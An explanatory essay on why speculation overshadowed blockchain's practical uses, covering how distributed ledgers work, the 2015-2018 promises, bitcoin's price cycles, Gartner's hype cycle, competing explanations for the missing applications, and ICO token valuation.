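# Why speculation overshadowed blockchain's practical uses, and what the episode says about AI investment

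## How distributed ledgers work and what was promised for them

A distributed ledger is a record of transactions that many parties keep in identical copies, using a shared procedure to agree on changes. A blockchain is a distributed ledger that stores its transactions in linked batches (blocks), so that anyone can detect a change to an old entry and such a change is difficult to make. The first blockchain to run was Bitcoin, which started in January 2009 and records payments in its own currency. From about 2015, banks, software companies and governments promoted the same design for other records, such as shipments, land titles, identity papers and transfers between banks. But most of the money and attention went to tokens, the units people hold and transfer on a blockchain, which buyers hoped would rise in price.

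People still disagree about whether that speculation displaced useful applications or whether there were few to displace. The question has come up again because people judge investment in artificial intelligence by comparing it with earlier booms, including those in blockchain, railways and fibre-optic cable.

### From a signed payment to a shared record

Miraz and Ali (2018), in *Applications of Blockchain Technology beyond Cryptocurrency*, an early survey of the field, follow a single payment from Bob to Alice. With the details of Bitcoin filled in, it goes like this:

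1. Bob's software writes a short message, in effect "move this amount from my address to Alice's", and signs it with a private key, a long secret number that only Bob holds. Anyone can check the signature against a matching public key. Nobody can forge it without the secret.
2. The software broadcasts the message to the network's nodes, the computers that hold copies of the ledger. Each node checks the signature and looks in its own copy to see that Bob has the money and has not already spent it.
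3. A node gathers waiting transactions, often a few thousand, into a block. It adds the hash of the previous block. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data; change one digit of the data and the fingerprint comes out completely different.
4. The network settles whose block comes next. On Bitcoin, operators known as miners race to find a number that, once inside the block, pushes the block's hash below a target. Nobody knows a better method than guessing, so the race burns a great deal of computation, yet everyone else can check the winning answer with one calculation. This is proof of work. Ethereum, the largest blockchain for running programs, dropped the race in 2022 for proof of stake, in which operators lock up tokens as a deposit, take turns at random to propose blocks, and lose some of the deposit if they cheat.
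5. Every node checks the new block and appends it to its own copy. Alice's money is now on record on thousands of computers.

Each block stores the hash of the one before it. If a forger alters a payment in block 100, that block's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in block 101. The forger then has to rebuild block 101 and every block after it, while honest miners keep adding new ones. Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, calculated the probability that a forger who is *z* blocks behind will ever catch up. If the forger has a share *q* of the computing power, and *q* is below one half, the probability is (*q*/(1 − *q*))^*z*. For a forger with a tenth of the power who is six blocks behind, that is about one in 530,000. A forger with more than half the power is certain to catch up eventually, so the security of the record depends on how much it would cost to acquire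 half.

Miraz and Ali also write that a private key encrypts the data in the blocks, which is a common mistake. On Bitcoin and Ethereum, the key signs transactions but does not encrypt them. Anybody can read every payment, although the payer appears only as an address.

Blockchain users do not have to trust a single record-keeper. A bank can refuse a payment, misstate a balance or fail, and its customers depend on it not to. No single operator of a blockchain has that power, which could matter a lot when several parties need a shared record but none will let another keep it. However, a blockchain protects an entry only after someone has made it, so if a shipper records a false weight, the ledger preserves it.

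This design also has drawbacks. Every node stores and checks every transaction, so adding computers adds copies but no capacity. Bitcoin handles at most about seven transactions a second. When more people want to transact than the blocks have room for, they bid against each other. On Ethereum, the resulting charges, called gas fees, priced out some applications. With no central administrator, nobody can reverse a payment to the wrong address or replace a lost key without persuading most of the network to rewrite its rules. Two strangers exchanging money may accept that, but a land registry would have to build a way around it, because it has to carry out court orders and fix surveyors' mistakes.

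### Why open blockchains come with something to trade

On an open blockchain, such as Bitcoin or Ethereum, anyone may run a node and compete to add blocks. The operators are strangers to one another, and they need to be paid because running the network uses electricity. The software cannot pay them in dollars, because it does not control any bank accounts, so it pays them in entries on its own ledger. Bitcoin's software creates 3.125 new bitcoins with each block and gives them to the winning miner, together with the users' fees. At roughly 144 blocks a day, miners receive 450 new bitcoins daily, worth about $21 million at the price of early December 2026.

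Paying miners in bitcoins works only if somebody will buy the bitcoins. Miners would earn nothing and switch off their machines if there were no market price, and few would compete if the price were low, so an attacker could acquire half of the computing power cheaply. An open blockchain therefore needs a token that trades, and people can start betting on the token before the ledger has any other use. The opportunity to speculate was part of the design, not something added later to a purely administrative technology. But the design does not require a mania, because a modest, steady price would pay for a modest amount of security.

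Ethereum, which launched in 2015, created more opportunities for speculation. It runs smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that execute when a transaction calls them. A short smart contract is enough to create a new token. This made possible the initial coin offerings of 2017 and 2018, in which projects sold new tokens to the public, often before they had a product.

Permissioned ledgers do without the token. Only approved organisations may run one (Miraz and Ali call this type "private"), and those organisations know each other's names and have usually signed contracts. If one cheats, the others can expel it or sue it. Each pays for its own computers because it wants the record. Miraz and Ali give two examples from American finance. The stock exchange operator Nasdaq was using a ledger named Linq to record dealings in private companies' shares, and the Depository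 Trust & Clearing Corporation, which settles securities trades, was working with the firm Axoni on swaps and other post-trade business. Members of a permissioned ledger lose some of the original appeal of the technology because they must trust whoever decides on admission, which raises the question of why that body should not simply run an ordinary database for them.

### The promises of 2015 to 2018

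In supply chains, distributed ledgers were supposed to let a buyer trace goods back to their origin in moments. In the best-known demonstration, by Walmart and IBM, tracing a packet of sliced mangoes to its farm took 2.2 seconds on a permissioned ledger. Walmart's staff had needed almost a week using existing records. Much of that gain presumably came from getting every supplier to enter its data in one shared format, which a conventional database would also require.

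The promise for identity was larger. In 2017 Accenture and Microsoft showed a prototype at the United Nations in New York that would let people carry proof of who they were across borders. It was meant to help the roughly 1.1 billion people who lacked official papers. Miraz and Ali expected the greatest benefits in developing countries, where governments would use blockchains to manage identities and record the ownership of gold, silver and diamonds, but they added that this would "strongly depend on national political decisions".

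The state of Vermont tried using a blockchain to track land titles, but the trial soon failed because the technology was too complex to be practical as an in-house record system, Roberts reported in *Why Blockchain Fails—and When It Will Succeed* (Fortune, November 2016).

In payments, blockchain was supposed to let banks lend and settle across borders without waiting for their records to agree. Ryan Zagone of Ripple, a cryptocurrency company that sold to banks, also expected firms like Uber and Facebook to want new ways of paying contractors around the world. Others at the bankers' event that Roberts covered thought the big banks could already do this and only needed to get better at it, with or without a blockchain.

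The survey by Miraz and Ali adds voting, health records, cloud storage, and the tracking of billions of internet-connected devices. It refers to "successful adoption" in several of these fields but mostly describes designs and proposals. Nasdaq's Linq is the clearest example of a system in use.

Roberts's article distinguished good uses of blockchain from bad ones more clearly than much of what came later. It argued that blockchain would be worth its complexity where institutions had to deal with parties they did not trust, as in cross-border lending and settlement, but that existing software would be better for internal records. At the event, Zagone was already joking that blockchain had seemed likely to "cure zika along the way", and Sue Hutchinson of D+H, the financial-software company hosting the event, thought the hype was coming to an end. Bitcoin cost about $700 at the time and more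 than twenty times as much thirteen months later.

### The price booms and busts

Bitcoin's price is a fair guide to the timing of the wider token market, though smaller tokens usually rose and fell further.

| Date | Price of one bitcoin, roughly | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | $1,000 | Start of the first boom that drew in the general public |
| December 2017 | just under $20,000 | Peak, with token sales in full swing |
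| December 2018 | $3,200 | Trough, more than 80% down |
| November 2021 | $69,000 | Peak of the second boom |
| November 2022 | $16,000 | Trough after the exchange FTX collapsed, about 77% down |
| October 2025 | $126,000 | Record |
| 6 December 2026 | $46,500 | About 63% below the record |

The latest fall was still under way in early December 2026. *Bitcoin's Four-Year Cycle* (Belov, 2026) put bitcoin 53% below its record on 2 December. It cost $59,818 that morning, a third less than a year before (Hostetler, *Current price of Bitcoin for December 2, 2026*, 2026). Four days later it stood at $46,506, even after rising almost 12% in 24 hours (EconoTimes, *Bitcoin Gains 11.83% as Crypto Market Value Climbs to $1.71 Trillion*, 2026). The same article put the value of all tokens together at $1.71 trillion. The data site Coingecko, whose own total for early December was slightly higher, listed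 21,071 coins, with bitcoin making up about half of the value.

### Gartner's hype cycle

The bankers of 2016 had borrowed the phrase "hype cycle" from Gartner, a consultancy that advises companies on technology. Jackie Fenn, an analyst there, drew the curve in 1995 for a one-off report and took inspiration for the names of its stages from John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*. Expectations run up the vertical axis and time along the horizontal one. A technology is supposed to pass through five stages:

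- the technology trigger, when a breakthrough attracts publicity, often before a usable product exists;
- the peak of inflated expectations, when a few early successes feed unrealistic hopes;
- the trough of disillusionment, when trials disappoint and companies and investors pull out;
- the slope of enlightenment, when the firms that stayed learn what the technology is good for and bring out better versions;
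- the plateau of productivity, when mainstream users adopt it.

Gartner presents the chart to clients as a way to help decide when to adopt a technology. Companies willing to take risks may move early, and others may prefer to wait until someone else has shown a return.

Cindy Taylor, a publisher who compared successive Gartner charts, noted that cryptocurrencies were heading for the trough in 2015 and were gone from the chart in 2016, when blockchain was rising towards the peak. By 2017 blockchain was on its way down. Taylor took the disappearance of cryptocurrencies as a sign of mainstream acceptance, but Gartner might equally drop a technology because its clients had stopped asking about it. This ambiguity makes it hard to judge the charts' accuracy afterwards.

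In August 2017 Gartner (2017) described blockchain as "having passed the peak" and listed it among the technologies likely to have the most transformative effects within five to ten years. Miraz and Ali thought this too cautious and forecast maturity in two to five years. Their forecast period ended at the start of 2023, and Gartner's ends in August 2027. The price of bitcoin more than quadrupled in the four months after Gartner's announcement. By late 2017, it had diverged from what businesses expected of blockchain technology, which was what Gartner was charting.

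### How well the curve predicts

Fenn's curve has no unit on its vertical axis, so Gartner's analysts place each technology by judgement. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the investor Michael Mullany reviewed the old charts after failing to find anyone who had. Of the technologies on the first chart, from 1995, object-oriented programming became commonplace, "emergent computing" vanished, and speech recognition, which looked nearly ready, took decades longer. Across all the charts, few technologies travelled the whole curve, and Gartner had failed to spot most of the important ones early.

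The Economist (2024), in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data. It found that "maybe a fifth" of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide adoption. Many others succeed through fairly steady growth, as cloud computing, solar power and social media did. The newspaper estimated that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough never recover. Its examples of fallen technologies include carbon nanotubes, 3D printers in every home, and Web3, the name promoters used when trying to sell a blockchain-based internet.

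Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases and found inconsistencies with what Gartner reported. They suggested still looking for the peak, the disappointment and the recovery, without necessarily keeping the model. *Modeling Hype* (2026), a conference abstract, describes the evidence as mixed but observes that decision makers often act as if the pattern were real.

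By contrast, *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a study of 151 technologies as showing that most pass through all five stages before they win wide acceptance. The study, *Picking the ICT technology winners* by Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen, draws on Gartner's charts from 2008 to 2017. Ten years is a short window, given that Gartner often allows five to ten for the last stretch alone. Gartner's analysts also assumed the curve when they placed each technology on it, so their placements are weak evidence that the curve exists. The Economist's count starts from Gartner's placements too, and the article gives few details of its method, so "a fifth" and "six in ten" are rough. But it at least tracks what became of each technology afterwards, which makes it the better guide.

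*Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) explains Gartner's hype cycle, including the recovery after the initial excitement, as the sum of two curves. The first is a bell curve for excitement, which spreads from person to person and then fades. The second is an S-curve for the technology's maturity, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a height set by the technology's limits. Because the bell curve eventually falls to about zero, the height of the plateau is the height of the S-curve. If engineers never make the technology much more useful, or few people need what it does, the S-curve stays near zero and the sum is a hump followed by a flat line, with no recovery.

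A simple model can produce the hump. In *Opinion formation dynamics*, Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler (2019) represent collective enthusiasm for an invention as the size of a public pool of information. Enthusiastic pieces arrive at a steady rate λ, and experts review the oldest piece first. If it is still enthusiastic, they return it to the pool as new. If it has waited longer than some time *T*, it has had time to incorporate the invention's faults and turned sceptical, so they discard it. While the pool is small, the experts reach every piece before *T*, so they discard nothing and enthusiasm grows at rate λ. As the pool grows, waits lengthen until they exceed *T*. A whole backlog then turns sceptical at once, and the experts discard pieces faster than new ones arrive. Enthusiasm collapses without a scandal, simply because criticism takes time to develop. Hashemi and colleagues deliberately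 leave out technical progress, so nothing in the model could sustain a plateau.

A long period of little interest doesn't prove that a technology has failed, either. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen point to software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. In 1996 one researcher warned that firms ignoring them might be committing "commercial hara-kiri", and three years later conceded, with a co-author, that the expectations had been too high. Interest returned with web services and again with AI assistants. The hype cycle is hard to refute if a technology can go through it any number of times, at any speed, and this helps people who have something to sell. David Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrency, argues that advocates of failed technologies like the model because it makes their eventual success look inevitable. By The Economist's count, a technology in the cycle's trough has about a four in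 ten chance of recovering.

Blockchain also fits Gartner's curve awkwardly because bitcoin's price can recover without any more shipments or land titles being recorded on a ledger. Since 2017 the price has twice fallen by more than three quarters and then reached a new record. On a price chart this looks like a climb out of the trough, but the plateau in Gartner's scheme means mainstream use.

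## Competing explanations for the missing applications

Chris Dixon leads the crypto fund of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and is one of the industry's most prominent investors. In February 2026 he accepted that blockchain's non-financial uses had not taken off and set out to explain why.

People who build, fund or study blockchains give four main reasons for the missing applications. Some say that speculation crowded out the useful work. Sceptics reply that there was little useful work for a blockchain to do. Venture investors blame American securities law, which they say held back useful tokens and let useless ones through. Others don't see speculation as a distraction, because the hope of profit brought in the users and paid for the networks. Many people hold more than one of these views, and *The long game for crypto*, Dixon's essay for a16z crypto, draws on three.

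### Speculation crowded out the useful work

Crowding out happens when one use of a scarce resource displaces another. Venture money that went into tokens did not go into slower projects, and programmers who could get rich by launching a token had less reason to write software for freight companies. Traders who expected to make hundreds of dollars from a transaction could outbid game players for block space, since the players made only pennies from theirs. Frauds also reduced public trust, even in honest projects.

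Some of the people who make this complaint invest in tokens for a living. In April 2024 Eddy Lazzarin, chief technical officer of Dixon's fund, a16z crypto, criticised memecoins, which are tokens that people trade mainly as a joke. According to The Block's *The memecoin 'casino' undermines crypto's long-term prospects* (2024), Lazzarin thought they made the whole field look like "a risky casino" at best, and that this damaged adoption, legislation and developers' behaviour. Another investor, Mike Dudas of 6th Man Ventures, defended memecoins. Dixon, in *Blockchain's two cultures*, calls the people who want to build new networks "the computer" and those who want to trade "the casino". Dixon thinks the press adds to the confusion, because a fortune won or lost is an easier story to tell than slow technical work.

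Basu and Gabbay (2020) suggest in a footnote to *Karl Marx and the Blockchain* that safe and useful blockchain software is very hard to deliver, so a competent development team that takes its time risks losing its place to dishonest or incompetent teams.

For *Techno-Utopians, Scammers, and Bullshitters*, Winecoff and Lenhard (2023) interviewed 21 operators, who worked on the technical or business side of blockchain platforms, and 8 investors between May and December 2022. The interviews lasted 30 to 90 minutes, and 22 of the 29 people were in North America. The researchers started with their own contacts and industry events, asked interviewees for further names, and stopped when new interviews no longer produced new ideas. They sorted the responses into promises, challenges, perils and solutions. The timing was revealing because token prices were crashing and the Terra project, the lender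 Celsius and the exchange FTX all collapsed during those months.

The interviewees wanted users to control their own data and money, vote on how platforms were run, and get financial services that banks denied them. Many saw speculators, or "degens", as a threat to these goals and hoped the crash would drive them away. One interviewee said that token holders who could vote on a platform's future mostly voted for whatever would make them money. Another said that Alameda Research, the hedge fund tied to FTX, was always selling the tokens of projects it had backed, and guessed that those tokens had lost about 90% of their value since listing. Several venture investors said their own backers pressed them hard to invest in blockchain companies quickly, especially ones that offered tokens. But investors also argued that their contracts stopped them from selling tokens early, and that good founders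 would avoid a firm that undermined its projects.

The interviews are good evidence of what insiders believed, but they don't measure how much useful work speculation displaced. The interviewees had an interest in blaming outsiders, and Winecoff and Lenhard warn that people recruited in this way may not be typical. The interviews also can't show where the money would have gone otherwise. Somebody who put $500 into a token in 2021 probably wasn't considering funding a blockchain land registry instead.

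### An ordinary database would have done the job

Perhaps applications such as the land registry were not worth building on a blockchain anyway. McKinsey's *Blockchain's Occam problem*, by the consultants Matt Higginson, Marie-Claude Nadeau and Kausik Rajgopal, argued this to executives in early 2019. Companies had identified more than 100 uses for blockchain, and the financial industry was spending about $1.7 billion a year on experiments, but the consultants found hardly any use that made sense and could work at scale.

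The title of McKinsey's "Blockchain's Occam problem" refers to Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest solution tends to be the best. In payments, a shared ledger could in theory replace the intermediaries that money passes through. But SWIFT, the cooperative that carries messages between banks, was already making the existing system faster and more transparent, and many start-ups were working on the same problem without a blockchain. Many financial institutions had cut their plans from tens of uses to one or two. McKinsey also thought a growing number of companies ran pilots mainly to look innovative, with little or no intention of building anything commercial.

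McKinsey's other complaint was that a shared ledger benefits a whole industry, so few companies want to lead the work on their competitors' behalf. This is a real obstacle, but a shared database would face it too. McKinsey still expected some good uses, and suspected they would come more from supply chains, identity and public records than from finance. But the application that later grew largest, the stablecoin (a token that keeps a fixed value, usually one dollar), was financial.

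Ruoti, Kaiser and colleagues (2019), in *SoK*, offer a test for whether a database would do. They analysed 132 industry documents to separate what blockchains can do from what promoters hoped for, and recommend starting with two questions:

1. Do several parties need to share control over the record?
2. Do several parties need to run the system together?

A blockchain is probably a good fit if both answers are yes, and probably needless overhead if both are no. If only one is yes, it makes sense when users also need to audit the record's whole history and stop a malicious member from deleting data.

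Vermont's land titles fail this test because one government keeps the registry and has the authority to do so. Walmart's mango tracing is a doubtful case, since a retailer that large can tell its suppliers which database to use. Competing shipping companies and the customs offices of several countries have a stronger case for a blockchain, and IBM and Maersk tried to serve them with a ledger called TradeLens. Ruoti and colleagues think a blockchain helps in such cases because each company may object to a rival hosting the record.

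Even then, the record can fail to match the goods. A dishonest supplier can attach two tokens to one crate, and the owner of a certified handbag can sell the certificate with a fake and keep the real bag. Ruoti and colleagues do, however, call blockchain an ideal platform for gambling games that have no random element, no hidden information and no link to outside events, because the ledger can hold the stakes and enforce the rules by itself. The most active game on Ethereum at the time was Fomo3D, in which players paid to extend a countdown and the last person to pay before it ended would win the pot.

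Bartoletti, Pompianu and colleagues (2018), in *Blockchain for social good*, applied a similar test to real projects. They searched the web, especially sites that rate token sales, for projects that said they used a blockchain, fitted the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and put social benefit first. By September 2018 they had found 120, nearly a third of them in philanthropy, and they looked up each project's funding, code and current state.

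Their test was a flow chart by Karl Wüst and Arthur Gervais. It rules out a blockchain if only one party writes to the record, if all the writers trust each other, or if they can rely on a third party that is always online. Of the 25 projects in the published results, only one had no need for a blockchain. Five had chosen an open blockchain where a permissioned one would have suited them better, and two had done the reverse.

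The flow chart takes each project's design as given, so this result is weaker evidence against the sceptics than it looks. A charity that decides to let strangers who do not trust each other write to a shared record does need a blockchain, but its donors may not have needed such a record. How the projects used the technology is better evidence. Smart contracts can release money automatically when a goal is met, but only 18 projects made any payments this way, while 43 moved all their money by hand. Transparency was a common selling point for charities, yet 34 projects gave donors no information about what their money had achieved, and only 15 gave any. Only 38 of the 120 had published code on GitHub, the main site for sharing software. However, 23 of those 38 had updated it in the past six months, a far higher share than the 8% in an earlier survey of blockchain projects of all kinds.

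Doug Meil, a software architect, saw the same vagueness inside a company that sold blockchain. In Communications of the ACM, he recalls working in IBM's health business in 2017, when an IBM executive said publicly that blockchain could address privacy concerns and give doctors a complete view of a patient. A worried customer asked whether its data would end up on a blockchain, and IBM's own blockchain group could not explain the executive's claims. It was unclear whether patients or hospitals would run the nodes, or which medical data would go on a ledger that every member could presumably read. Leaders in Cleveland, Meil's home city, then made blockchain an economic strategy. The strategy had stalled by late 2021, and the one specific use Meil could identify in it was transferring car titles.

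### The law favoured useless tokens

Dixon puts much of the blame on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US investment regulator. The argument appears in a16z crypto's *How bad policy favors memes over matter*. A shorter version ran in the Financial Times in April 2024.

The SEC mainly uses the Howey test, from a 1946 Supreme Court case, to decide whether something is a security. Under this test, something is a security if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Suppose a start-up sells a token to fund the building of a payment network. The buyers are counting on the start-up's managers, so the token may well be a security. If it is, the start-up has to follow rules written for company shares, and trading platforms hesitate to list the token. A memecoin has no managers or plans, so its buyers are not relying on anyone's efforts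 and the rules do not apply. Launching a memecoin is therefore legally safer than launching a token meant for practical use.

A project can in principle escape securities regulation by handing control to a broad community, as Bitcoin and Ethereum did, but Dixon says the SEC never made clear how others could qualify. He calls for long waiting periods before holders can sell their tokens, and for disclosure rules designed for tokens.

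Dixon was right about memecoins. In February 2025, the SEC's staff stated that typical ones are not securities. The law also affected what useful projects did. Some operators Winecoff and Lenhard interviewed disliked venture capital but thought it necessary because selling tokens to the public seemed legally riskier. Others planned to hand their platforms over to users eventually, and saw a lower risk of trouble with the SEC as one benefit.

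The timing is a problem for this explanation. All the projects Bartoletti and colleagues counted had a stated purpose, and 26 had raised money through token sales by September 2018, when the SEC had brought few cases against such sales. Securities law cannot easily explain why most of the funded projects had still not published any code. American law doesn't apply everywhere, either. Switzerland's regulator issued guidelines in February 2018 that treated tokens with a working use differently from investments, so if Dixon is right, useful tokens should have done better there. Dixon's fund also has a stake in the argument, since it has invested in several blockchain projects that could gain from friendlier rules.

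### The hope of profit paid for the networks

Basu and Gabbay noticed that investors kept returning to blockchain after each disaster, which is puzzling if the technology is nearly useless, because a mere fad should have died. By 2020, Basu and Gabbay could name only two proven successes, Bitcoin and Ethereum, and both were of interest only as stores of value. The field's first decade was also full of thefts and blunders, including an exchange that lost 17,000 bitcoins by restarting a server that did not retain its data.

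One explanation is that profit attracted people to blockchains from the start. Winecoff and Lenhard reject their interviewees' complaint about speculators on these grounds, comparing it to a claim that "customers who are hungry are an affront to restaurateurs". They cite earlier research in which the prospect of profit was a core reason people started using blockchains. They also point out that the technology depends on self-interest, since operators follow the rules because they profit from doing so. It is therefore hard to object when other people come to it for money. Winecoff and Lenhard are not defending speculation, however. They doubt that anyone can design incentives that hold up against every kind of behaviour, and they find little evidence that blockchains have widened access to finance.

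One interviewee gave Donald Trump's digital trading cards as an example of how speculation brings in users. Many buyers knew nothing about crypto, but to do anything with a card, they first had to learn how to get some of the network's own token to pay the gas fee.

In the 2026 essay, Dixon argues that finance has to come first. The internet had basic connections and protocols long before it had social media, and blockchains may likewise need hundreds of millions of people using them for payments, savings and trading before games or media applications can find an audience. Dixon does not defend all speculative activity, and says that years of scams, along with "regulatory attacks", destroyed trust in tokens.

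The social-good projects give some support to the idea that speculators paid for useful work. Bartoletti and colleagues report that token sales raised $346.4 million, based on the projects' own figures. Conventional backers, such as private investors and international organisations, gave eight projects $65.3 million. Without the token boom, most of the funded projects might have had no money. About 43% of the funded projects had published code, compared with 27% of the rest, but with so few projects the difference could be chance, and having money makes it easier to write code.

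Dixon's account is hard to falsify because his funds plan over ten years or more, and any number of years without a popular non-financial application can count as groundwork. People can at least check the figure of "hundreds of millions" of users. Speculators also may not pay for what other users need. They might pay for faster trading, which would not stop a supplier from putting a false label on a crate.

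### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations imply different outcomes when a ledger has no token, when transaction fees fall, and when the law becomes clear.

| Explanation | Ledgers with no token | When fees fall | When the law becomes clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculation crowded out useful work | They do better than open blockchains, because there is nothing to bet on | Applications that high fees had priced out return and grow | Useful work gains only if the rules also restrain speculation |
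| Few good uses existed | Most close, or carry on as something close to an ordinary database | Trading fills the cheap space, or the space stays empty | Trading may grow, but other uses stay rare |
| The law favoured useless tokens | They do well, because securities law hardly affects them | Little changes, except that memecoins become cheaper to trade | Useful tokens multiply and memecoins lose ground |
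| Profit brought the users and the money | They struggle to attract members and funding | Trading grows first, and other uses may follow | Activity grows where people can still profit and shrinks where they cannot |

If ledgers without a token fail, that fits both the sceptics' explanation and the one based on profit, so the reasons for failure matter. Members might leave because the ledger was no better than their old database, which would support the sceptics. Or they might like it but refuse to pay for something that also helps their competitors, a problem that a token is meant to solve by rewarding early members if the network grows. Believers in crowding out can also explain such failures, because a ledger without a token can still lose its programmers to the token market and have its reputation damaged by that market's scandals.

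Falling fees are a cleaner test of crowding out, but people may also stay away because blockchains are hard to use. At an industry conference Winecoff attended in 2023, a panel asked who in the audience had lost tokens by mismanaging their private keys, and nearly half raised their hands. If people at an industry conference struggle with keys, the general public would probably do worse, however low the fees. Crashes are another test of crowding out. If the 2022 interviewees were right about speculators, useful applications should do well in the years after a crash.

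A partial test of the legal explanation began in 2025, when the United States passed a law on stablecoins. Dixon counts their rapid spread since then as strong support for the theory. But stablecoins are an awkward precedent, because people do not buy them hoping the price will rise, and they were already widely used before the law. Dixon expects the CLARITY Act, a bill before Congress, to help other kinds of token in the same way. It would set rules for token markets through the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives (Revell, 2026, *Trump crypto meeting signals US 'not going to slow down'*). In August 2026 the White House hoped to have the bill signed by September, but Congress had still not passed it in mid-November (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*). In a report summarised by Bulusu (2026) in *Democratic Senate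 can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process*, DefiLlama Research and the crypto exchange Bybit considered it possible but unlikely that the outgoing Senate would advance the bill before 3 January 2027.

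## Initial coin offerings in 2017 and 2018

Founders completed more than 2,000 initial coin offerings (ICOs), or public sales of new tokens, between the start of 2017 and the spring of 2018. Most founders promised a useful service, so the sales are good evidence of what happened when speculators' money was available to build applications.

A utility token is the only form of payment that the finished service will accept. *The ICO Paradox* (Holden and Malani, 2019) compares selling these tokens in advance to an amusement park selling ride tickets to pay for building the rides. In 2017, though, buyers could often resell their tokens to each other within weeks, while the service was still only a plan.

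A typical sale went like this:

1. The founders published a white paper, a document setting out the service, the team, the timetable and the terms of the sale. They also started advertising. Half of the projects had opened their Twitter account no more than three months before the sale.
2. Many founders first sold tokens at a discount to chosen buyers, in what they called a pre-sale.
3. The founders put a smart contract on Ethereum. A buyer who sent it two ether (Ethereum's own token) might get 2,000 new tokens in return, which the contract recorded against the buyer's address. A standard from 2015 called ERC-20 gave such tokens the same basic commands, so an exchange that could handle one could easily add another.
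4. An exchange listed the token, and anyone could trade it. Among tokens that reached an exchange, the median wait after the end of the sale was 16 days.

The figures on Twitter accounts and waiting times come from *Digital Tulips* (Benedetti and Kostovetsky, 2018). Benedetti and Kostovetsky combined data from five ICO-tracking websites with results from their own searches, and counted 9 sales in 2015, 74 in 2016 and more than 1,000 in 2017.

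### Selling before building

A token buyer could sell within a few weeks, and to profit needed only to find somebody more optimistic. Shareholders in a private start-up usually have to wait years to sell, until another company buys the business or it lists on a stock exchange, and they profit only if the company still looks valuable by then.

Founders could sell early too. According to Benedetti and Kostovetsky, the public sale covered 60% of the tokens in the average ICO, and issuers commonly kept some of the rest for themselves and their staff. Listed tokens had an average total value of $54.7 million on their first day of trading. At that valuation, a founder with a tenth of the tokens had more than $5 million on paper, perhaps before anyone had written the software. A few very large sales pull this average up, but founders in smaller sales had the same incentive to sell early.

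Pre-sales gave some buyers an even easier profit. A buyer who got a 30% discount made 43% if the token began trading at the public price. The share of ICOs that had held a pre-sale rose from 1% of those completed before July 2017 to 57% of those in early 2018.

Venture funds usually pay in instalments and can refuse the next one if the founders have made no progress. An ICO could bring in a project's whole budget before work began. The founders' remaining tokens gave them a reason to keep going, but publicity could raise the price faster than programming could. Benedetti and Kostovetsky found that a token's price rose by about 0.3% more in a day for each tweet its project sent that day, although heavy tweeting over the previous month went with lower returns. (Projects also tweet more when they have good news, so the tweets may not have caused the rises.)

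### What a payment token should be worth

A utility token works like a currency for one service, so economists value it with the equation they use for currencies:

*MV = PQ*

In the equation *MV* = *PQ*, *M* is the number of tokens, *V* is the velocity (how many times a year the average token changes hands to pay for something), *P* is the price of the service in tokens, and *Q* is the quantity of the service that people buy in a year. In dollars, this means that all the tokens together are worth the service's annual sales divided by the velocity.

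Suppose customers buy $100 million of services a year and each token changes hands 20 times a year. The tokens then need to be worth only $5 million. A customer buys some tokens and spends them, the provider sells them for dollars to pay the rent, and about 18 days after their last use the same tokens pay for something else. Changing the assumptions changes the answer a great deal:

| Annual sales | How the tokens circulate | Value of all tokens |
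|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Each changes hands 20 times a year | $5 million |
| $100 million | Each changes hands 5 times a year | $20 million |
| $100 million | Owners lock up 80%; the rest change hands 20 times a year | $25 million |
| $100 million | The average token changes hands once in five years | $500 million |
| $10 billion | Each changes hands 20 times a year | $500 million |

The tokens for the service with $100 million in annual sales can be worth $500 million only if nearly all of them go unspent. If each token in use is spent 20 times a year, customers need $5 million worth, or 1% of the total. The owners of the other 99% must be waiting for a higher price.

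They might be right to wait if the service is going to grow. But a utility token pays no dividend, so the whole return has to come from a rise in its price. If investors want 30% a year for taking the risk and plan to hold for five years, the tokens must be worth about $1.86 billion at the end. At a velocity of 20, that requires sales of $37 billion a year, about 370 times the starting level.

This calculation assumes that customers must pay in the token, that the token carries no share of profits or valuable voting rights, and that velocity stays the same. The last assumption is the least reliable, because owners who expect the price to rise stop spending their tokens, which lowers velocity and pushes the price up further, and owners who expect it to fall hurry to sell. The velocity of 20 is only an illustration, because few ICO projects ever had enough customers to measure it.

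Bitcoin had no ICO, but better data are available for it. In *The quantity theory of crypto*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Lewis (2026) applied the same equation to bitcoin. Lewis started from an estimate that people make $146 billion a year of bitcoin transactions below $10,000 each, a rough cut-off for retail payments. With 21 million bitcoins and a velocity of five, which studies suggest for illicit payments, that supports a price of about $1,400, when bitcoin actually cost around $70,000. Even if bitcoin carried as many payments as Visa, at the velocity of a payment card that people top up and empty every month, it would be worth about $34,000. Lewis concludes that the price must rest on beliefs about future use, and adds that about 60% of bitcoins had not changed hands in the past year. Many owners say they hold bitcoin as a store of value, which Lewis sets aside, but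 that argument is much weaker for a utility token that buys cloud storage or taxi rides.

### Faster ledgers and locked tokens

The equation implies that improving a ledger can lower the value of its tokens. A cheaper, faster ledger attracts customers, which raises sales, but it also lets each token circulate faster. If an upgrade increased sales from $100 million to $130 million and velocity from 20 to 40, the tokens' value would fall from $5 million to $3.25 million. Holden and Malani call this the ICO paradox and credit Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, with an earlier version. In their model, selling utility tokens makes more financial sense when the ledger is less efficient. A firm with an efficient ledger would do better to charge customers an ordinary fee and sell investors a share of the revenue.

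I would not lean on the exact trade-off.

Holden and Malani define velocity as the number of transactions the ledger makes possible for each token. Once a ledger settles payments in seconds, people's habits probably matter more than its speed.

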